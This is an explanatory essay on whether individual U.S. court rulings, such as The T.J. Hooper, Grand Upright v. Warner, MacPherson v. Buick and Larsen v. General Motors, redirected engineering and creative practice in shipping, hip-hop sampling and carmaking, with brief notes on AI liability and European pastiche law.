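# When single court rulings redirected the engineering practices of an entire industry

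## How can a lawsuit between two parties change what an industry builds?

A civil lawsuit settles a dispute between its parties, but some lawsuits in the United States have a reputation for changing how a whole industry designs its products, including those of firms that weren't involved in the case. People have said this about lawsuits involving record labels, carmakers, software publishers and social media companies. It is hard to check whether a lawsuit caused such a change, because industries change for many reasons and courts often rule on practices that companies are already abandoning.

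The standard teaching example is a shipping case, which *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) calls a mainstay of first-year courses on torts, the law of wrongful injury. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, each towing three barges of coal north. An easterly gale caught them off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow sank. Four other tugs with similar tows had left the Virginia Capes the same afternoon and took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. Three of their masters testified that they had received weather reports by radio. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* also had radio sets, but these belonged to the masters personally and did not work properly, so neither tug received the forecasts.

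No statute required a tug of this kind to carry a radio receiver, and the tugs' owner denied any duty to supply one. The trial judge disagreed, and the owner appealed. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the trade's failure to generally adopt receivers was not a complete defense. Hand reasoned that reasonable care and common practice usually coincide, but that a whole trade may be slow to take up a new device, and that courts "must in the end say what is required."

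The legal scholar Richard Epstein (1992) argued in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* that radios were already widespread on coastal tugs, although Hand's opinion reads as if the court were pushing the industry forward. The trial ruling supports Epstein. In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.* (1931), Judge Coxe relied on a tug master, called by the tugs' own side, who testified that 90 percent of coastwise tugs had sets. Coxe found that the use of radio was nearly universal and based the owner's duty on that finding. Hand upheld the result but denied that any such custom existed.

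Judge Coxe counted every receiver on board a tug, whoever had bought it, so by his count the ruling could change little except who paid for the receivers and maintained them. Judge Hand counted only receivers supplied by tug owners and found a single towing line that supplied them, so by his count nearly every owner had something new to buy. Hand also admitted that he hardly needed his famous principle, because some tugs had receivers and others did not, and the court could simply side with the careful ones.

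Epstein has a larger stake in the facts because he defends custom as a legal standard across much of tort and contract law, as he repeated in *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*. His defense is stronger if the trade adopted radio on its own. But even readers who don't share his view of custom can question whether the ruling led practice or followed it. The same question applies to every lawsuit that people credit with changing an industry.

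### Whom a decision binds

Court cases produce several kinds of outcome, and news reports can make them sound alike. Their legal reach differs a great deal.

| Outcome | What happens | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling on a motion to dismiss | Before trial, the judge asks whether the facts the plaintiff alleges would, if proved, support a legal claim | The parties, in that case; other judges may find the reasoning persuasive |
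| Trial verdict | A jury decides what happened and who owes what | The parties |
| Appellate precedent | A higher court decides a question of law | The parties, and lower courts in the same jurisdiction; courts elsewhere may follow it or not |
| Settlement | The parties agree to end the case, usually without admitting fault | Normally only those who sign |
| Consent judgment | A judge enters the parties' settlement as a court order | Normally only those who sign, but the court can punish a breach |

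A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss has not yet proved anything but can continue the case, usually into discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over internal documents. *Strict Liability and Product Liability*, from Open Casebook, includes an Illinois case in which the plaintiff lost part of his suit at the dismissal stage. Gerald Miller fell from a truck after a bullet ricocheted from target practice in a gravel pit, and he sued on the theory that anyone who fires a gun must pay for the harm, however careful they were. In 1995 an appeals court threw out those claims, even assuming Miller's version of events was true, because Illinois law did not hold shooters liable regardless of care. A claim that the city had been careless survived.

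Miller's lawyer had cited a remark by a federal appeals court that seemed to favor Miller. The Illinois judges answered that the remark had no basis and did not bind them. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains. A precedent from one state's highest court therefore leaves the other forty-nine states free to disagree. A manufacturer that sells one design nationwide may still find it simplest to build for the strictest state.

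### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most of the injury cases depend on negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused the plaintiff a kind of injury the law recognizes. Proving causation means showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm.

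Under strict liability, someone hurt by a defective product can recover from a commercial seller without showing that the seller was careless, so the dispute is over whether the product was defective. Richard Ausness (2012), in *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!*, sets out the usual kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a bad weld on one ladder. A design defect is a fault in the design itself, so every unit has it. Many courts ask the plaintiff to show an alternative design that would have prevented or reduced the injury. Failure to warn means the maker left out reasonable instructions or warnings.

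Design defect claims affect engineering most obviously, because a company that loses a case over its design has the same problem in every unit it has sold. The term "strict liability" can be misleading here, because a court that asks whether a better design was feasible is asking something close to whether the maker behaved reasonably. The law on warnings has moved in the same direction. In 1982 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that asbestos makers had a duty to warn of dangers even if nobody could have known of them at the time, partly to encourage research into risks. Two years later, in a case about an antibiotic that stained a child's teeth, the same court limited that ruling to its own circumstances and asked what the maker could have known. Ausness reports that most courts now take the later view.

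Defendants whose products carry words and images have two further defenses. Section 230, a federal statute, shields website owners from liability for what third-party users post. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that the statute does not protect software in general. Defendants can also argue under the First Amendment that a claim would penalize them for the content of speech, which the Constitution may forbid.

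### How much care is enough

Hand's tug opinion established that following custom would not always protect owners from liability, but it gave no method for deciding when a trade had fallen too far behind. He supplied one fifteen years later, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). On January 4, 1944, a row of barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier after two men had readjusted the mooring lines. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it, and it sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, the man in charge of the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke away.

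Was the barge's owner partly to blame for its own loss? Hand wrote that the duty to take precautions depends on three variables: the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury if it happens (L, for loss), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

Suppose a safety measure costs $2 million, and without it a company runs a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 million loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million, which is more than the measure costs, so the company has a duty to take the precaution. The break-even probability is 0.4 percent. Below that, the company could reasonably decline to spend the money.

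This calculation assumes that the measure removes the danger entirely. If it only cuts the chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.7 percent, it prevents an expected loss of $1.5 million, so the company need not spend $2 million on it. The formula also explains the company's incentives only if the company could pay the $500 million, which is doubtful for the largest harms.

Hand assigned no figures in the case of the *Anna C*. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours of daylight, because the wartime harbor was crowded, the January days were short and barges were constantly being moved. Although he was famous for refusing to defer to an industry, he declined to rule on nights and added that if custom let bargees sleep ashore, custom should perhaps control.

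### From one case to many firms

Precedent is the formal way a ruling against one defendant comes to affect others. Counsel Stack, a legal database, lists 250 later cases that cite the Second Circuit's tug opinion, including suits against makers of aircraft, industrial presses and tires. These citations show how widely the legal idea spread, but they are not evidence that any of those manufacturers changed a design.

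A lawsuit can influence what other firms build even if it sets no precedent. Other plaintiffs' lawyers learn from a verdict what a jury will award damages for, and a large settlement has much the same effect, so a competitor with a similar product has reason to expect the next complaint. *Technology Issues and Product Liability*, which Richard Morrow wrote for a National Academies volume on innovation, describes how courts can hold a company liable for a product that met accepted industry standards when it was built, and how juries with little scientific training decide complex technical questions. Morrow suggests that an engineer working under these conditions may begin to feel that judges have the final say on what counts as good design.

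Insurers spread a lawsuit's effect further, because an insurer that has paid for one kind of accident can raise premiums for every client exposed to it. Insurance also influences the courts. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect the availability of insurance to inform judgments about how much liability it is reasonable to impose on AI.

Company lawyers often act before a court has ruled definitively. A 2026 article in Corporate Compliance Insights warns businesses that no single federal standard defines reasonable care in AI, and that courts will probably piece one together from industry practice, internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony. A lawyer who believes this has reason to advise a client to watch its rivals' practices and treat its own policy documents as future evidence. If many firms get the same advice, they may change together without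 any court ruling.

Lawsuits can also influence an industry more publicly through standards bodies, the organizations that write its technical specifications. A committee can turn the lesson of a lawsuit into a specification that reaches firms that never read the case. In their survey of reported technology cases, Hurwitz and Lu found that complying with a standard almost never decided a case in the defendant's favor, and that departing from one was rarely enough by itself to lose. Courts treated standards mainly as evidence, much as Hand treated custom. Yet a voluntary standard can become mandatory in practice when customers write it into contracts or insurers insist on it, so it may govern what firms build even though no judge would treat it as conclusive.

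Discovery puts a company's own records in front of a jury and sometimes the public. Good engineers write down their data and the reasons for their choices, and Morrow worries that a plaintiff can turn those notes against the company. Companies can respond with what he calls defensive design, which includes formal analysis of how a product might fail, worst-case testing and repeated review. They can also investigate less or write less down, in which case a lawsuit can change an industry's practice for the worse. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the threat of liability to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks.

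Rulings also lose detail as they pass through these channels. Morrow, citing 1983 work by George Eads and Peter Reuter, notes that engineers learn from product liability that they must make safe products, but not how to do it or how safe the products must be. The tug case was unusual in naming a device that an owner could buy, and such clarity may help explain why only some rulings change practice.

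### Testing a claim of cause and effect

To decide whether a ruling changed an industry, one needs to know what firms built before and after it, and what else changed at the time. *The T.J. Hooper* provides weak evidence of such a change. One witness testified that 90 percent of tugs had radios before the ruling, but Hand found that only one line supplied them to its tugs. Neither opinion could include figures on how many receivers owners bought afterward. Radio was also spreading through almost every kind of business, and by 1932 Hand could describe an adequate set as cheap and reasonably reliable.

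When a precaution such as a radio gets cheaper, companies are more likely to buy it. Courts are also more likely to find that companies owed it, because the lower price reduces B, the burden of the precaution in Hand's formula. A ruling and a change in practice can therefore arrive together because the device got cheaper, even if the ruling didn't cause the change.

Makers of aircraft and punch presses both faced product liability suits, but aircraft became far safer over a century while many punch presses kept crude guards. Ausness attributes this partly to some manufacturers investing more in safety than others. He also argues that when progress depends on inventions from other fields, a manufacturer cannot speed it up, however much liability it faces.

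A company that fears a lawsuit may redesign its product when the complaint arrives, years before a judge rules. Because practice already looks settled by the time of the decision, the ruling seems to have changed nothing, even though the lawsuit prompted the redesign.

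## Did one 1991 judgment end dense sampling in hip-hop?

Hip-hop producers of the late 1980s made songs partly by copying a few seconds of a funk or soul record into a digital sampler, looping them to make a groove, and laying shorter fragments on top, such as a horn blast or a line from a political speech. On December 17, 1991, a federal judge in New York ruled against the rapper Biz Markie for using a sample without permission, and many accounts credit the ruling with ending this style. The law firm CLL (2021), for example, writes that it "profoundly changed" hip-hop and made it too expensive to use more than one or two samples in a song.

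The 1991 ruling probably sped up a change that was already under way. Dense sampling disappeared from the charts within about two years of the ruling, but the number of samples in hit songs had begun to fall before it, and major labels already knew that they needed permission.

### How producers built a track

The musicologist Amanda Sewell sorts samples by their function in a song. Structural samples repeat continuously and form the groove. Surface samples decorate or interrupt it, like a brass hit that comes once a bar. Lyric samples contain recognizable words.

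Public Enemy's "Night of the Living Baseheads" (1988) uses all of these. McLeish (2023), in *Hip-hop sampling aesthetics and the legacy of Grand Upright v. Warner*, identified at least 23 samples in the song. The groove is a loop of saxophone, guitar and percussion from a 1970 record, and the producers stop it at one point for a sample of a Temptations singer calling for quiet. Most hits were much simpler. "Parents Just Don't Understand," which DJ Jazzy Jeff & the Fresh Prince released the same year, has two samples.

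A record usually carries two copyrights. A music publisher usually controls the one in the composition, meaning the music and words, and a record label usually owns the one in the recording of a particular performance. A producer who samples the record copies both the composition and the recording, and so needs permission from both owners. A song with 23 samples could need as many as 46 permissions. If the producer instead hires musicians to replay the passage, which is called an interpolation, the producer needs only the publisher's permission, because this doesn't copy the recording.

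### The ruling against Biz Markie

Biz Markie's 1991 album *I Need a Haircut* included "Alone Again," which used three words and some of the recorded music from Gilbert O'Sullivan's ballad "Alone Again (Naturally)." Biz Markie's lawyers had written to O'Sullivan's brother, who was also his agent, enclosing a tape and asking for consent. Biz Markie's label, Cold Chillin' Records, released the album without that consent.

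In *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records, Inc.* (1991), Judge Kevin Thomas Duffy began his opinion with "Thou shalt not steal." The defendants admitted using the song, and Duffy concluded that the only remaining issue was who owned the copyrights. He decided that the plaintiff did, partly because the defendants had asked for a license. He granted a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the infringing conduct while a case continues. He also referred the defendants to federal prosecutors, who, according to CLL, never filed charges.

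Duffy did not discuss fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, for example in a parody. Charles Cronin, commenting on the case for a George Washington University collection, criticizes Duffy for not considering whether three words and a repeated accompaniment figure were enough to infringe. Cronin adds that a request for permission does not prove that a copyright is valid or that the use would violate it. Falstrom (1994), in *Thou Shalt Not Steal*, called the opinion "devoid of reasoning or precedent" and wanted the court to give artists standards they could rely on.

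The defendants had also argued that unlicensed sampling was common in rap. Duffy dismissed this in a footnote as "totally specious." Like Judge Hand in the tug case, he refused to let a trade's custom excuse its conduct. But the evidence showed that clearance, getting permission from the rights holders before release, was also customary. Every defendant who testified knew about it, and Warner Bros. Records had a department for it. Biz Markie's own lawyers recalled in a letter that Cold Chillin' had cooperated with them to secure the rights when the samples came from the Eagles.

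This testimony is evidence against the claim that the ruling created the clearance system. At most, the ruling made it riskier to skip a step that large labels already recognized. That could still matter a great deal, since an injunction can stop a label from selling an album it has already paid to make and promote, and the referral raised the possibility of criminal charges.

The ruling was a weak precedent because it was a trial judge's temporary order, which no other court had to follow. Some judges cited it anyway. In a 1993 New Jersey case that GW Law summarizes, the defendants argued that they had taken too little of the plaintiff's song for the two works to be similar, and the judge rejected the argument, citing Duffy's opinion.

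A stricter rule came in 2005, when the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, decided *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films*. The case concerned a guitar sample that the group N.W.A. had taken from Funkadelic for "100 Miles and Runnin'." According to CLL's summary, the court held that copying any part of a recording without permission is infringement, however short the sample. "Get a license or do not sample," the judges wrote, although they left fair use available as a defense. The decision came too late to have affected hip-hop in the early 1990s.

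The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, disagreed in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016). The producer of Madonna's "Vogue" had copied a fraction of a second of horns from an older dance record. The judges found that a general audience would not recognize the source and held that such trivial copying does not infringe the copyright in a recording. The same sample could now be unlawful in Nashville and lawful in Los Angeles, so a label that sells records in both cities has reason to follow the stricter rule.

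### What the charts show

To find out how sampling changed, McLeish chose about 50 songs for each year from 1988 to 1993 from three Billboard charts, including commercial pop-rap that earlier scholars had mostly ignored. McLeish identified the samples in each song by ear and with WhoSampled, a fan-built database, and sorted them into Sewell's types.

The average number of samples per song peaked in 1989 or 1990 and then declined, reaching 2.5 in 1993. In 1990, N.W.A. had a charting song with 17 samples and Ice Cube had one with 15, but the highest count for any song fell to 14 in 1991 and 11 in 1992. McLeish notes that no song in the corpus released after the ruling had more than 15 samples, but this was already true of songs from 1991, and Duffy ruled only two weeks before the end of that year.

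The mix of samples changed too. Structural samples grew from about 40 percent of all samples in 1988 to 59 percent in 1993, while surface samples peaked in 1990 and then fell to 7.38 percent. By 1993, 60 percent of songs contained an interpolation. The share of songs with no samples stayed at about 10 percent from 1989 to 1991 and then fell, so a larger share of hits used at least one sample after the ruling, but producers had stopped combining many samples in one song.

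This pattern is what one would expect if producers had to start paying for every sample. A producer who pays for each source will drop the half-second horn blast and keep the loop that carries the whole song. Producers also repeated one sampled phrase as a hook, which requires clearing it only once. A change in fashion alone would not obviously explain these choices. But the pattern is not enough to identify which event made producers start paying, because a series of legal threats from 1989 onward would have had much the same effect as a single judgment.

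McLeish acknowledges that correlation is not causation but is confident that the ruling played an important role. Part of the measured decline could also be concealment, since producers who fear a claim have a reason to disguise their samples. McLeish failed to identify a source in fewer than ten cases, but that figure excludes samples that went unnoticed.

Sewell had earlier followed five acts over ten years: De La Soul, Salt-N-Pepa, Public Enemy, A Tribe Called Quest and the Beastie Boys. Their average peaked at 4.1 samples per song in 1989. Sewell counts a groove built from several records as one sample, while McLeish counts each source, so the groove of Tone Lōc's "Funky Cold Medina" is one sample for Sewell and four for McLeish. Despite this difference, both studies show the decline beginning around 1990.

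Sewell and McLeish disagree about whom the decline affected. McLeish objects that all the acts Sewell studied, except Salt-N-Pepa, sampled more than their contemporaries did. The wider corpus suggests that pop-rap artists, who had rarely used more than a couple of samples, kept sampling about as much as before. The decline was therefore largest among the artists for whom clearance would have cost the most, which again suggests that cost mattered.

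The most direct statistical test is a master's thesis, *All Samples Cleared!* (Brandão Saúde, 2020). It applied an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of a measure before and after an event, to selected Billboard hip-hop, rap and R&B charts from 1990 to 1993. The thesis could not establish a causal effect on the number of samples, the percentage of samples that were interpolations, or the number of charting songs from major labels.

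The method suits this question because it can distinguish an effect of the ruling from a decline that had already begun. But the data cover only about two years on each side of the ruling, so a modest effect could easily go undetected. A stronger study would compare American hip-hop with similar music that the ruling could not affect.

### Earlier claims and a new sound

Rights holders had made claims over samples before Biz Markie's case. The Turtles, a 1960s pop group, had sued De La Soul over a sample on the trio's 1989 debut album, and they settled out of court. Vanilla Ice had also faced a claim over his use of "Under Pressure," by Queen and David Bowie. A settlement leaves no judicial opinion for others to cite, which may be one reason histories of sampling law tend to start with Duffy's ruling.

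In a 2004 interview that McLeish quotes, Public Enemy's rapper Chuck D said that defending against a claim was too expensive, so the group had to change its whole style "by 1991." McLeish takes him to mean the Grand Upright ruling, but Chuck D's date fits the earlier claims better. McLeish also hears the new production style on *Apocalypse 91*, which Public Enemy released before the ruling. If Chuck D's memory is right, the threat of lawsuits, rather than Duffy's judgment, first changed the group's music.

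Tastes were also changing. In 1990, Dr. Dre worked on the N.W.A. song with 17 samples, but that year he also built "Murder Rap," by Above the Law, around a sampled synthesizer that sounds like a siren. He developed this into G-funk, a slower, smoother style with synthesizers and live instruments, and his album *The Chronic* made it very popular after December 1992. Snoop Doggy Dogg's "Who Am I? (What's My Name?)," which Dr. Dre produced in 1993, has two samples and seven interpolations. Other artists copied the sound. Public Enemy's "I Stand Accused" (1994), which McLeish hears as an imitation of West Coast rap, has four samples.

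G-funk's connection to copyright weakens it as a rival explanation. Dr. Dre liked interpolation because re-recording a passage gave him control over each instrument, but it also spared him the fee for the original recording. McLeish therefore treats his method as partly a response to legal risk. Producers who then copied him may have been thinking only of sales, but copyright costs had helped to shape the style they adopted. Counting samples cannot separate these artistic, commercial and legal motives.

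The ruling's effect is clearest in the career of Biz Markie, who lost the case. His next album, *All Samples Cleared!*, has four samples, down from 12 on the previous one.

### What clearance costs

To clear a sample, an artist or label has to find the owners of the composition and the recording, send them the new track, and agree on terms with each. Either owner can refuse, as O'Sullivan did, or name any price.

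This system is hardest on songs with many samples, because the owners' demands add up. If each publisher asks for 15 percent of the new composition's income, one sample is easily affordable, but seven would take 105 percent. The owners of the seven recordings would still want their own fees.

For *Creative License*, McLeod and DiCola (2011) interviewed more than 100 musicians, managers, lawyers and others about the clearance system. They also estimated what it would cost, at present-day rates, to license the samples on two celebrated albums: *Fear of a Black Planet*, which Public Enemy released in 1990, and *Paul's Boutique*, which the Beastie Boys had released the year before. They concluded that nobody could release either album commercially today.

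This estimate is good evidence about the licensing market two decades after the ruling, but it does not show what a label would have paid in 1991 or how much of the later price was due to Duffy's ruling. It also prices the albums as released, although a producer facing such a bill would cut samples or replay them, as many did. The estimate better explains why a label would refuse to revive the dense style than why the style faded.

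### How caution can enlarge a right

A market for permissions can also grow with little help from judges. Gibson (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, calls this process doctrinal feedback. It depends on how American courts decide fair use. Judges weigh four factors, and the most important is whether the copying harms the market for the original work. They are more likely to find harm if people ordinarily pay for that kind of use.

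Gibson illustrates the process with a user who wants to put a small part of someone else's work into a new one. In the first year, nobody sells licenses for such uses, and the user has an 80 percent chance of winning on fair use. The user buys a license anyway, because losing could mean an injunction and damages far above the fee. Others do the same, and by the third year there is an active market for licenses. In the fourth year, a user who goes to court without a license has only about a 20 percent chance of winning, because the judge can see that others pay. Uses that once seemed clearly free then look risky, cautious people license those too, and the cycle repeats.

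This can happen without anyone behaving badly or lobbying for a wider right. A user who refuses to pay is in a weak position as long as others keep paying. Gibson gives the example of a copy shop that refused to pay publishers for excerpts in university course packs. It lost in court in 1996, partly because its competitors had agreed to pay.

Distributors and insurers add to the pressure because each can require a license before a work reaches the public. One film that reportedly cost $218 to make needed another $230,000 in licensing fees before a distributor would accept it. Gibson expects the feedback to be strong in music too, because labels have money to lose, several companies may have to approve a release, and listeners can easily hear a literal copy.

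Duffy used a crude version of the same reasoning when he treated the defendants' request for a license as evidence of the plaintiff's rights. If Gibson is right, hip-hop's clearance system could have become entrenched even without the lawsuit against Biz Markie. But doctrinal feedback can't explain *Bridgeport*, the strictest American decision on sampling. The Sixth Circuit based that decision on its interpretation of the copyright statute, whereas the licensing market matters mainly to fair use.

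Gibson (2020), in *Rights Accretion Redux*, later corrected parts of his argument. He had assumed that users of copyrighted work are cautious, but other scholars had since argued that creative people may be more willing than most to take risks. He also decided that he had overemphasized caution, because even a user who is indifferent to risk will often buy a license. If a license costs $10,000 and going without one carries a 20 percent chance of a $150,000 judgment, the expected loss from going without is $30,000 before legal fees.

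Gibson also corrected his 2007 view that it was nearly impossible for users to agree among themselves to stop buying unnecessary licenses. Documentary filmmakers showed otherwise by publishing a shared statement in 2005 of what they considered fair use and persuading their insurers to accept it. He also welcomed the Ninth Circuit's "Vogue" decision as a sign that some defendants do resist. Yet he admits that as a consultant he still tells clients to buy the license, even when he is fairly confident they would win in court.

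In *Risk Taking and Rights Balancing in Intellectual Property Law*, Asay (2019) replied to the original article that risk-taking companies can offset the feedback. A start-up often depends on an untested idea, so it may go ahead without a license and fight the resulting lawsuit, which gives judges a chance to limit the right. Established companies sometimes do the same when the potential commercial gain is large enough.

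This reply fits technology better than it fits sampling. A start-up can launch its own product, whereas a rapper in 1991 usually needed a label's approval to get a record into shops. Winning a fair use case may also save a technology company's whole business, but a producer who wins the right to a two-second horn sample gains very little for the legal fees. Gibson's corrections weaken the reply further, because they imply that cost alone can lead even bold users to buy a license.

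### A different answer in Europe

European courts have recently given samplers more room, in a case that lasted 27 years. In 1997 the producers of "Nur mir," a song by the German rapper Sabrina Setlur, looped about two seconds of rhythm from Kraftwerk's 1977 track "Metall auf Metall." Kraftwerk began fighting the producer Moses Pelham over the sample in 1999. According to *Metall auf Metall* (Klassen-Rock, 2026), the dispute went before Germany's Federal Court of Justice five times and the European Union's Court of Justice twice.

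The EU court ruled in 2019 that sampling a recording without permission can infringe the producer's rights, but not if the sample has been made unrecognizable to the ear. Germany introduced an exception for caricature, parody and pastiche on June 7, 2021, and its judges then asked what "pastiche" covers. In April 2026, the EU court answered that a new work can qualify if it evokes an existing one, differs noticeably from it, and uses its characteristic elements in a recognizable artistic dialogue (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'*, 2026). Tribute, humor and criticism can all count. Nobody has to prove the musician's intent, as long as someone who knows the original would recognize the pastiche.

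Some lawyers had hoped that the pastiche exception would cover nearly every creative reuse. IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) stresses that the court refused to go that far, and that the exception does not cover hidden imitation or plagiarism. On September 3, 2026, the German court applied the test and held that the Kraftwerk sample was lawful as pastiche, according to Beckmann's *Volltext BGH liegt vor* (2026).

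Together, the two EU rulings would treat the parts of a dense track differently. Chuck D said that Public Enemy's individual sounds were unrecognizable once separated, and fragments altered that much would not infringe. A recognizable loop with an artistic connection to its source might qualify as pastiche, but a recognizable horn blast without one would probably still need a license.

Other musicians are already testing the European pastiche exception. By late October 2026, an appeals court in Frankfurt had considered it in another music dispute (Schlinger, 2026, *OLG Frankfurt setzt sich in Urteil mit Pastiche-Schranke auseinander*). But the exception removes only part of the risk for a label that sells the same recording in Europe and the United States, so the label may keep clearing every sample.

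## What did product liability rulings change in cars and machines?

Manufacturers made very different choices after four American rulings, on a car wheel, a steering shaft, a fuel tank and a table saw. A manufacturer that fears an injury lawsuit can redesign the product, inspect it more carefully, or go on selling it and pay the people it hurts.

Only the wheel case, *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), supports the claim that a single ruling can redirect an industry, and only partly, because carmakers had begun testing wheels before the court required it. By the time appeals courts ruled on the steering shaft and the fuel tank, federal regulators had already ordered safer designs. Most table saw makers never adopted the safety device at issue in the saw case.

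### The wheel on a 1910 Buick

In August 1888 a man named Heizer was feeding grain into a farmer's new threshing machine in Missouri when its cylinder broke apart and a piece struck him in the head, killing him. His widow sued the manufacturer, but the Missouri Supreme Court rejected her claim because the company had sold the machine to the farmer and had no contract with Heizer. Lawyers call this contractual link privity. Courts didn't require it for inherently dangerous products such as poison, but the Missouri judges thought a thresher was more like a handsaw. Drake (2010) opens *The Tort Revolution* with this case and calls the outcome predictable for its time.

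The privity rule suited carmakers, who could put a dealer between themselves and the driver. In *Unmanageable Risks*, Sally Clarke (2005) argues that carmakers sold their cars outright to independent dealers instead of employing agents partly because of liability for defects.

Donald MacPherson, a gravestone cutter, bought his Buick from a dealer in Schenectady, New York, on May 17, 1910. One of its wooden wheels later collapsed while he was in the car, throwing him out and injuring him. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it, although a reasonable inspection could have revealed the bad wood. Makers of horse-drawn carriages knew how to inspect wheels. One of them, Adelbert Payne, testified that he never accepted a painted wheel because he wanted to see the quality of the hickory.

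New York's highest court ruled for MacPherson against Buick in March 1916. In the opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a manufacturer must make a product carefully, "irrespective of contract," if the product is reasonably certain to endanger people when carelessly made and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it. Buick argued that it owed a duty only to the dealer, but Cardozo pointed out that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car. As the maker of the finished car, Buick also had to put the components through "ordinary and simple tests" and could not rely on its supplier's good reputation.

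The title of Columbia Magazine's *How a Broken Wheel Led to the Birth of Modern Product-Liability Law* expresses the conventional view of the case, which some scholars think overstates the legal change. *A Revisionist History of Products Liability* argues that manufacturers generally owed a duty in tort from the beginning of the mass market, and Cardozo cited an earlier Kentucky decision against the maker of the Oldsmobile. In *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, Van Detta (2026) adds that New York's mid-level appeals court slowed the ruling's effect.

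Testing also began before the ruling. *Horseless Age*, a trade magazine, reported a rise in front-wheel failures in 1909, and General Motors, Buick's parent company, was testing an Oldsmobile wheel by March 1911. The company had reason to test wheels even without a court order, since drivers whose wheels kept breaking might buy another make.

The ruling changed how carmakers used their tests. Clarke cites an earlier study by Cornelius Gillam, who found that carmakers in the cases he reviewed never relied on the disclaimers in their standard warranties. They argued instead that they had been careful, the defense Cardozo's opinion had suggested. Ford stressed nine tests in a 1916 lawsuit. By 1927 a wheel supplier was sending Ford's lawyers descriptions of its inspections and laboratory tests, and the legal files included a comparison of primers for wooden wheels. In a photo caption, Clarke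 writes that Cardozo had shown carmakers that evidence of tests and inspections was their best defense.

Carmakers' later practice closely matched the ruling. The court named a specific task, and carmakers then collected proof that they had performed it. But a test report can persuade a jury without making a wheel safer. Deaths per 100,000 registered cars fell from 306.7 in 1913 to 105.9 in 1926, but much besides the ruling changed in those years. Engineers standardized materials, and Underwriters' Laboratories, a testing body founded by fire insurers, began to inspect car parts. The number of states with laws on electric lights rose from 14 in 1921 to 45 in 1925. Clarke gives much of the credit for safer brakes, bumpers and glass to this mix of public and private oversight.

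Carmakers also remained free to leave safety features out. In 1932 Alfred Sloan, the president of General Motors, wrote to a member of the du Pont family that it was "not my responsibility to sell safety glass." Cardozo's rule did not clearly apply to that decision, because an ordinary window could be well made and still cut people badly in a crash.

### The steering shaft in a Chevrolet Corvair

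On February 18, 1964, Erling Larsen was driving a borrowed 1963 Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision drove the steering shaft backward into his head. The shaft was a solid piece that began 2.7 inches ahead of the front tires and ended directly in front of the driver. Larsen's lawyers compared it to a spear and claimed that it had made his injuries worse, though not that it had caused the crash.

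General Motors replied that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safer to occupy during a collision. It had won with this argument in *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a case about a car's frame. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, reasoned that a car's intended purpose does not include collisions, even if the manufacturer can foresee them. *"Intended Use" and the Unsafe Automobile*, a law review note on Larsen's case, called courts' long reluctance to impose such a duty on carmakers "peculiar."

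In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit rejected the company's view as unrealistic. The court cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in a crash that injures or kills someone. It also quoted the company's own safety engineer, who had written in 1962 that two-car collisions were so common that engineers had to evaluate a car's structure under those conditions. The court ruled that carmakers had to take reasonable care to limit injuries in a collision, though they did not have to build a crash-proof car or "one that floats on water."

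The company would owe damages only for the extra harm. If the crash alone would have broken Larsen's arm, and the shaft added a head injury, General Motors would pay only for the head injury. Because the trial judge had dismissed the case without a trial, the appeals judges assumed that Larsen's account was true and sent the case back without deciding whether the Corvair was defective.

Steering column design changed in the four years between Larsen's accident and the ruling. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, which created federal safety standards for cars. General Motors fitted its 1967 models with an energy-absorbing steering column, which gives way in a crash instead of striking the driver at full force. Marquis reported in *The General Motors energy absorbing column* that tests on many vehicles showed it would improve drivers' chances of surviving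 head-on collisions. On January 1, 1968, before the Eighth Circuit ruled that March, a federal standard began to limit how far a steering column could move backward in a test crash at 30 miles per hour.

The ruling therefore did not produce the new steering column. The threat of lawsuits might have contributed, since General Motors was already defending many claims over the Corvair. But Larsen argued that other cars had better protection against this danger, so some engineers had dealt with it without being legally required to.

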